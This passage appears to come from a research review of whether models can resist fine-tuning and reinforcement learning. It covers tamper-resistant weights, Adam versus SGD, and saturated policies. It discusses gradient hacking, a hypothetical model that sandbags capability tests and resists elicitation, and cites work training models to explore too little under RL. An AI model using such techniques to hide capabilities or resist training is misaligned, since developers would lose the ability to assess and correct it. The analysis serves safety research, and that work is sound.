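In the comments, Gao predicted that the method could work only for constant functions, and Pope confirmed this. Gao also pointed out that a penalty on large weights would not stop the method from working. If a normalization layer multiplies its values by 0.00001 and then subtracts 0.01, the next ReLU still outputs only zeros, even though both parameters are tiny. Pope started the reverse experiment, in which a network that outputs sin(x) would resist retraining to a constant. This would have been a harder test, because information would have to pass through the protected layers, but the post gives no results.

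### Image models trained against simulated Adam

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to stop people from fine-tuning released image models for a forbidden task. Their method alternates ordinary training on the original task with simulated fine-tuning on the forbidden one. The simulation runs 50 steps of Adam, measures how well the resulting model does on the forbidden task, and adjusts the starting weights to make it do worse.

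In the main test, the original task was to recognise ten ImageNet classes, and the forbidden task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning by SGD with momentum, the protected model reached 10% to 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. An unprotected model reached 85%, and a model trained from scratch reached 63%. The protected model still scored 96% on its original task.

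Deng and colleagues also compared optimizers, and the protected model stayed near 10% under SGD with momentum but reached 50.2% under Adam by epoch 20. This is the closest to a direct test of whether Adam defeats resistance that holds against SGD, and the result is more striking because the simulated fine-tuning had used Adam. Their default learning rate of 0.0001 is low for SGD with momentum and ordinary for Adam, which could account for part of the difference, but it was high enough for the unprotected model to learn well with momentum.

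It is less clear that small gradients were responsible. With the usual classification loss, a model that gives all ten classes a probability of 10% has a gradient of −0.9 for the correct class's score, close to the largest possible magnitude of 1. If tiny gradients protected the model, they must have shrunk in earlier layers or cancelled out across examples.

When Deng and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of the protected model, accuracy stayed at 10.0% for ten epochs, so the layers below probably passed on very little information about the CIFAR-10 images. The protected model resembles Pope's network in this respect, except that the same layers still worked on the original images.

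### Tamper-resistant language models

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method, TAR, for language models whose weights anyone can download. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first suppressed hazardous knowledge with a conventional method. Then, over 750 rounds, they simulated 64-step fine-tuning runs with AdamW and adjusted the weights so that the model's predictions on hazardous topics would stay as uncertain as possible throughout those runs.

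Tests of the protected model used up to 26 fine-tuning setups, usually of 500 steps, with AdamW, Schedule-Free AdamW, Adadelta, and SGD with Nesterov momentum as the optimizers. Average accuracy on hazardous biology questions was 35% after fine-tuning, compared with 61% to 66% for earlier defences and 25% for guessing. The score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 67% to 55%.

In one run of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the fine-tuning loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after about 200 steps. A flat loss curve does not show that the gradients vanished or that the parameters stood still. A thousand full-size steps at this rate can move a weight by 0.02, as much as the typical initial size of a weight in OLMo 2. For about the first 200 steps, the model's predictions were nearly uniform over its 128,256 tokens, so the gradient for the correct token's score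 was close to −1. It seems more likely that the steps went in unhelpful directions than that they were small. The plateau also lasted longer when Tamirisa and colleagues simulated longer runs, which suggests that TAR had fitted the weights to a range of training paths.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested TAR with AdamW at several learning rates. At 10⁻⁶, accuracy was only 31% after 510 steps. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it passed 60% after about 126 steps, and at 10⁻⁵ after about 66. By that point in both runs, the learning rates for all steps added up to between 0.0006 and 0.0007, which is roughly the furthest any weight could have moved. The run at 10⁻⁶ had reached only 0.0005 when it ended, so TAR may have been close to failing there too.

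### The argument from TAR

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* builds an argument on this kind of result. It considers a hypothetical model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Its developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers to find out what the model can really do. The model would have to resist that fine-tuning to keep its abilities hidden.

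TAR directly optimizes a model's parameters to resist fine-tuning, with full control over the data and the optimizer, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo that resistance. A gradient hacker can influence training only through its own representations and outputs, which *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation* treats as a subset of what the developers of a tamper-resistant model can control. If gradient hacking is the harder task, it should be hard for current models too.

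The post includes several caveats. Resistant parameters might exist even though TAR cannot find them, and later methods will probably be better. Developers also apply tamper resistance after pretraining, but a model might develop its own objective earlier. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning on known correct answers, and several commenters thought reinforcement learning would give a model more opportunities.

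TAR was trained against a simulated attacker that used AdamW, so its failure is good evidence that parameters which resist an Adam-style optimizer are hard to find. But the retest does not show whether fine-tuning succeeded because of Adam's rescaling or for another reason, and TAR may never have relied on small gradients.

### Why poor conditioning can survive Adam

A more durable defence makes the loss far too steep in some directions. To see why Adam doesn't solve this problem, take a model with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. The output is 1, the target is 1.1, and the loss is

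L = ½·(a·b − 1.1)²

The table shows how far the first step changes the output at a learning rate of 0.001. The change needed is 0.1.

| Starting point | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the loss divided by 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |
| a = 1,000, b = 0.001 | 100 | 1 |

Shrinking both gradients by the same factor slows SGD in proportion but does not slow Adam, as Adam's scale invariance predicts. In the last row, the output is the same as before, but any change in b now affects it a thousand times as much as usual. Adam's overshoot is a hundredth of SGD's, but it still goes ten times too far because it controls the size of each weight's change, not the effect on the output.

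A lower learning rate would fix the overshoot, but it would also slow every other weight in the network. In this example, developers could give b its own learning rate. But in a large matrix, a steep direction is usually a combination of thousands of weights, so setting a separate learning rate for each weight can't isolate it.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, derived a defence from conditioning under plain gradient descent. They wanted to make it slow for a model to relearn data that it had been made to forget. For convex losses, they prove that the delay, measured as the total excess loss during relearning, is at most

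(largest curvature / smallest curvature) × excess loss at the start

Their method therefore raises the loss on the forgotten data and mixes random noise into the weights, which is meant to worsen the conditioning. In image classifiers retrained by gradient descent, it generally delayed relearning for a long time while keeping the model useful.

The result reversed with Adam. Tran and Woo used Adam to train an image generator because, they write, gradient descent alone cannot. Adding the full method to two existing defences shortened the delay by about 4%, from 538 to 517 in one case and from 530 to 507 in the other. They suspect Adam's dynamics caused the reversal, but the effect is small, and the model and task changed along with the optimizer. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the delay, so raising that limit doesn't guarantee slower relearning even under gradient descent.

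### Locking a model through its weights

Rosati and colleagues create much stronger imbalances with a method called SpecDef. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a constant and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's output stays the same. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes the approach as a lock on all further training.

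When SpecDef was applied to five layers of Llama-3.1-8B with a constant of 10,000, fine-tuning with AdamW broke the model within about 13 steps on average at every learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Rosati and colleagues count a run as broken when its perplexity doubles. Before fine-tuning, SpecDef hardly changed the model's benchmark scores, even at much larger constants.

The defence depends on there being a minimum learning rate below which models don't learn usefully. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at rates below about 10⁻⁶ with either SGD or Adam, so a model that needs an even lower rate to stay stable is effectively untrainable. Rounding is one possible cause of this minimum. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, so a full-size Adam step of 10⁻⁶ is lost to rounding unless the program keeps a more precise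 copy of the weights. Protection through rounding would not require small gradients.

They also considered the opposite approach, making the loss flatter, and judged that a naive version was unlikely to work because flatter regions allow larger stable learning rates. Adam's rescaling is another reason to doubt it.

Millidge expected better preconditioners to defeat protection that relies on poor conditioning. Rosati and colleagues tested this with Muon and with Sophia and AdaHessian, two optimizers that estimate curvature. Muon worked best. With it, the model often relearned the removed knowledge at a constant of 1,000, but broke in every run at 100,000. With Sophia, the model broke in every run at 1,000, and with AdaHessian at 10,000. These optimizers only approximate second-order methods, so the tests don't rule out that an exact method would succeed.

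Small constants could instead make the model easier to train. At one learning rate, Muon reached 29% accuracy after 765 steps on the unmodified model, but an average of 53% after 335 steps with a constant of 1,000. This may be because, as in the two-weight example, a step of the same length changes the modified model's output more.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough can undo any protection of this kind with a linear increase in model size.

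SpecDef would be little use to a gradient hacker. It makes training destroy the model instead of teaching it something new, so a circuit inside the model would probably not survive either. It also blocks harmless training, and developers would quickly notice that every run diverged.

### Comparing optimizers directly

No published experiment appears to compare Adam, SGD and Muon under matched conditions at removing a trained-in behaviour. The SpecDef study comes close with its runs on a model that had forgotten hazardous knowledge but had no protection against relearning it. AdamW brought accuracy above 60% in about 26 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while Muon took about 316 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the highest rate tested. However, these runs measured recovery of knowledge, not removal of a behaviour, and learning rates are not directly comparable between the two optimizers.

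Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, studied the unintended loss of knowledge during fine-tuning. Most open models are pretrained with Adam, and fine-tuning them with Muon gives worse results than fine-tuning them with Adam. Qu and colleagues found evidence that switching to Muon disrupts pretrained knowledge, and that stronger updates disrupt more of it. Limiting the updates with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, narrowed the gap between Muon and Adam. None of these models was built to resist training, so the results show only that the choice of optimizer can affect what fine-tuning erases.

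The optimizer used to remove knowledge from a model can also affect how well the removal withstands later fine-tuning. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compares Adam with simpler methods, including a version that keeps only the sign of each update and a zeroth-order method that estimates gradients from loss values alone. When fine-tuned on 40 examples of the forgotten data, models that had used the zeroth-order method, alone or mixed with gradient-based steps, relearned less than those that had used Adam, a more precise optimizer.

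### Learning rate and lasting change

In experiments on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps changed how well training removed a behaviour, so Adam's full-size steps are not all that matters. In one setup, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise, and the model initially did so. The researchers wanted it to mention elephants in both cases, so mentioning cats was the unwanted behaviour. They trained it only on prompts where the flag was 0, where it already behaved correctly, and then checked whether it had started to mention elephants when the flag was 1.

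The experiments used Adam with LoRA and learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. In several setups, a high rate removed the unwanted behaviour in some number of steps, S. At a rate N times lower, the learning rates add up to the same total after N·S steps. With N between 6 and 30, the behaviour often survived 6·N·S steps at the lower rate, and in some setups 50·N·S. The number of steps needed to remove the behaviour varied up to about fourfold between repeated runs, so a factor of 6 is only modest evidence of a real difference between the rates, but chance is unlikely to explain a factor of 50.

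Noise might explain part of the result. The training examples showed behaviour the model already had, so the gradients may have pushed only weakly, on average, against the unwanted behaviour. The random walk described earlier moves a weight by about α·√T in T steps. If the learning rate α is N times lower, the weight needs N² times as many steps to move the same distance, which is N times more than if the number of steps were inversely proportional to the rate. For the learning rates compared, this extra factor would be 6 to 30. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the largest factors.

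High learning rates also damaged other abilities in many of the setups. Training on a few examples, such as 40, often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the unwanted behaviour. The researchers took this to mean that the high rate had suppressed those abilities rather than erased them.

In the retest of TAR, by contrast, undoing the defence took nearly the same total learning rate, summed over steps, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, perhaps because the training data targeted the missing knowledge directly. The sum of Adam's steps therefore limits how far the weights can move but does not determine whether a behaviour disappears. A circuit could survive many full-size steps at a low learning rate and then disappear quickly at a higher one, so a test at a single rate can badly overestimate the circuit's resistance to training.

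## Experiments on saturated policies in reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments on resistance so far, developers supplied the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own. It samples answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A model that almost never gives a certain answer therefore almost never receives a gradient about it. The policy, which is the model's probability distribution over its outputs, is saturated in this case.

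### The gradient for an unlikely answer

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives answer A with probability p = σ(z). Answer A earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, so the expected reward is p. Its gradient with respect to z is the slope of the sigmoid:

p·(1 − p)

Sampling gives the same average. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by the answer's reward. The model gives answer A with probability p, and that answer contributes 1 − p. For any other answer, the reward and the contribution are both zero.

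At p = 10⁻⁶, the expected gradient is about one millionth. Supervised fine-tuning on answer A would have a gradient of almost 1, because the loss is −log p and the developers supply the answer.

In the earlier examples, a saturated unit received a tiny gradient at every step. Here, nearly every sample gives a gradient of exactly zero, and one in a million (p = 10⁻⁶) gives a gradient of almost 1. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single sample is about √p, or 0.001, so for Adam this gradient is not equivalent to a small, steady one.

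### Vanishing gradients without sampling noise

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. For a single prompt, the length of the expected gradient is at most

6·L·γ·s^(2/3)

L is the number of tokens in an answer, γ bounds how strongly the parameters can affect the model's scores, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. If nearly all the answers earn the same reward, the gradient nearly vanishes, even when that reward is poor. The true gradient can be far below this limit, and in the two-answer example it equals s².

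They first looked at seven text-generation datasets and found that three had many prompts whose rewards were low and barely varied. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the average training reward was 0.11 before training and 0.10 after reinforcement learning with Adam. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.49.

Poor sampling could explain that result, so Razin and colleagues also trained classifiers with few enough labels to calculate the expected gradient exactly. For 10% of the examples, the pretrained network gave the correct label very little probability. Reinforcement learning with Adam did not reach a high reward on these examples within 5,000 passes through the data, but supervised training quickly did. SGD did worse than Adam, and changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference with either optimizer.

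Even without sampling noise, Adam does not necessarily turn an example's small gradient into a full-size step. Razin and colleagues explain that Adam normalises the gradient of the whole batch rather than each example's contribution. The other 90% of the examples use the same weights and largely determine both m and v. Adam can enlarge a weight's small gradient, but an example's small share of a large gradient stays small.

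If z in the two-answer example had its own parameter and received the exact gradient, it would behave like the saturated sigmoid in the earlier calculation. Adam would therefore bring it out of saturation far faster than gradient descent would.

Razin and colleagues prove a similar slowdown for gradient descent with very small steps on a linear model with orthogonal inputs. The time to learn the correct label grows at least as fast as 1/s² in reinforcement learning, but only as ln(1/s) in supervised training. If each input had its own weights, Adam would remove most of this difference. The classifiers share weights across inputs, which is a plausible reason why Adam did not remove it in their case.

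A higher learning rate did not help on NarrativeQA either. The default rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ gave a training reward of 0.10, and rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave 0.01, 0.05 and 0.04. A higher rate multiplies every prompt's contribution equally, so the saturated prompts' share stays negligible. Sampling more randomly and rewarding randomness with an entropy bonus also failed.

A short supervised phase worked much better. After 40% of the usual supervised steps on just 1% of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase. A saturated policy is therefore much easier to change when developers have even a few correct answers.

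### Models that learn to give up

Razin and colleagues experimented on policies that were saturated before reinforcement learning began. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied policies that become saturated during reinforcement learning. They wanted models to solve a task when they could and otherwise choose a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know". The reward was 1 for success, c for the fallback (with c between 0 and 1), and 0 for an error.

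They prove that as the probability of any one outcome, p_o, approaches 1, the length of the expected gradient is at most

G·(1 − p_o)

where G is a constant that depends on the network and the length of the task. The proof uses the fact that the three probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. This makes it possible to write the gradient of the expected reward using only the two rarer outcomes, each weighted by its small probability. If a model falls back 99.99% of the time, the gradient is at most a ten-thousandth of G. The result covers expected gradients, not the noisy estimates that training uses.

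In a maze task with c = 0.4, two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, reached a 100% fallback rate within a few steps and stopped solving mazes. The initial success rate was about 20%, so always falling back earned more than the starting policy. The gradient therefore pushed the model towards the fallback and then vanished, so the model stayed there. With c = 0.1, the model instead stopped using the fallback. Entropy bonuses did not preserve success at any strength tested.

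The same collapse occurred in language models. With RLOO, a 1.7-billion-parameter model came to abstain on every math training problem, and a 4-billion-parameter model never won or lost a game of Minesweeper. Arora and colleagues list AdamW as the optimizer for math and Adam for Minesweeper, both with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but do not name one for the maze. They do not report comparing optimizers or learning rates, so the experiments show that policies can stay saturated under Adam-style optimizers, but not whether SGD would have done better or worse.

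Their remedy changes the objective. Instead of the expected reward, it maximises

(1 − c)·log(probability of success) + c·log(1 − probability of error)

In the two-answer example, maximising log p instead of p changes the gradient from p·(1 − p) to 1 − p, which stays close to 1 when p is tiny. The algorithm approximates this by dividing the weight of each success by the number of successes among the answers to the same prompt, with a small constant to reduce noise. Unlike Adam, this normalises each prompt separately. The new method reached 21% success in mathematics with the smaller model, and 77% success with 6% errors in Minesweeper.

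Even this method needs some successful attempts. In the maze with c = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 sampled attempts collapsed to the fallback, while runs with 64 still had some success.

### When every answer earns the same reward

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, give the advantage, the weight that each answer receives in training, as

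A = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If every answer earns the same reward, the numerator is zero for all of them. Programs often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves briefly that the advantages are then exactly zero. The group therefore contributes nothing to the policy gradient, whatever the optimizer. Unlike a closed ReLU and the other causes of a zero gradient, this one needs no special structure in the network.

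A KL penalty, which many developers add, may still produce a gradient. It grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only this penalty remains when the rewards in a group are equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates. Adam can enlarge the penalty's gradient, but that gradient pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour and so helps to preserve that behaviour.

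Some developers discard these groups. *COPO* (2025) describes DAPO, an algorithm that filters out prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Filtering avoids wasted computation but gives the model no new information about those prompts.

A policy can become saturated by accident, but a model might also keep its policy saturated deliberately. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to resist reinforcement learning by exploring too little, with mixed success.

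### Learning from other prompts

When one set of prompts gives a zero gradient, the weights can still change because other prompts train them too. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this with a small language model that had to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never sampled a correct path. A basic version of GRPO failed, and so did three methods meant to help when rewards are rare.

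The same basic algorithm succeeded when half the training problems were easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. The model earned rewards on those problems, and what it learned from them eventually led it to correct answers on the hard graphs.

Training on easier problems helped only when what the model learned from them was useful on the harder ones. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on the larger graphs. Mixing all the difficulty levels worked, so developers may not need to know in advance which problems will help.

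### One success in a million answers

If p is one in a million and each step samples 1,024 answers, as in Arora and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the model gives the rare answer about once every 977 steps. A run of 1,000 steps has a 36% chance of never sampling it.

If a weight receives no gradient from any other prompt, its gradient is exactly zero between successes. Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, decays during that time, but there is no gradient for Adam to enlarge.

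When a success occurs, its gradient of almost 1 becomes about 0.001 after averaging over the batch. With β2 = 0.999, Adam's first step is about 2.5 times the learning rate, and the weight moves by about 25 times the learning rate in total. Both values are a little lower than for a fully isolated gradient, because v still includes some of the squared gradient from the previous success.

This enlargement could eventually bring the policy out of saturation. If 4,096 weights contribute to the choice, each with an input of 1, and the learning rate is 10⁻⁶, one success raises z by about 0.1 and makes the answer about 11% more likely, so the next success tends to come sooner. At this pace the answer would become common after roughly 15,000 to 20,000 steps, but Arora and colleagues trained their mathematics models for only 1,000 to 1,500 steps.

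In practice, other prompts keep v from fading. Suppose their gradients for the weight average zero and have a typical size of 0.01. Then √v stays near 0.01, and a success moves the weight by only about a tenth of the learning rate. The table shows how far the weight moves towards the rare answer over 977 steps, in multiples of the learning rate.

| Gradients over 977 steps | β2 = 0.999 | β2 = 0.95 |
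|---|---|---|
| Steady gradient with the same average | 977 | 977 |
| One success, no gradients from other prompts | 25 | 5.8 |
| One success, with gradients from other prompts | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last case, the other prompts also move the weight at random by about 31 learning rates. The successes would need about 100 million steps to outweigh that noise in a single weight, though perhaps far fewer across many weights.

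GRPO's normalisation helps somewhat. If one answer in a group of 32 succeeds, its advantage is √31, or about 5.6, and each failure's is about −0.18. This would raise the step from a tenth of the learning rate to about half of it, if the other prompts' gradients stayed the same. But GRPO rescales those prompts' rewards too, so the gain may be smaller.

### Adam and SGD in reinforcement learning

If Adam does so little for rare successes, SGD might work as well as Adam in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared SGD with AdamW in *Do We Need Adam?*. They trained language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using a much higher learning rate for SGD. SGD matched AdamW and sometimes beat it. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, averaged 55.8% on six benchmarks after training with SGD and 55.6% with AdamW.

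In that model, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights by more than 10⁻⁵, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Adding momentum to SGD did not change its figure, but RMSprop, which rescales gradients without momentum, changed about 14%. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the rescaling enlarges updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

This is good evidence that small gradients can keep weights still under SGD but not under Adam, even in reinforcement learning. But a weight can change without changing what a circuit does, and since the scores were similar, the task probably did not require most of AdamW's extra changes.

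Those changes may be partly random. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely each new gradient matched the direction of Adam's running average of earlier ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The result was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, so the reinforcement learning gradients largely lacked the consistent sign that Adam needs to take full-size steps.

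They also found that √v varied about 22 times less between parameters in reinforcement learning, and took this as a sign that rescaling each parameter's update separately matters less there. This inference is weaker because the values of √v were also smaller overall. Shrinking every gradient equally would reduce the spread in √v without making Adam's rescaling matter less.
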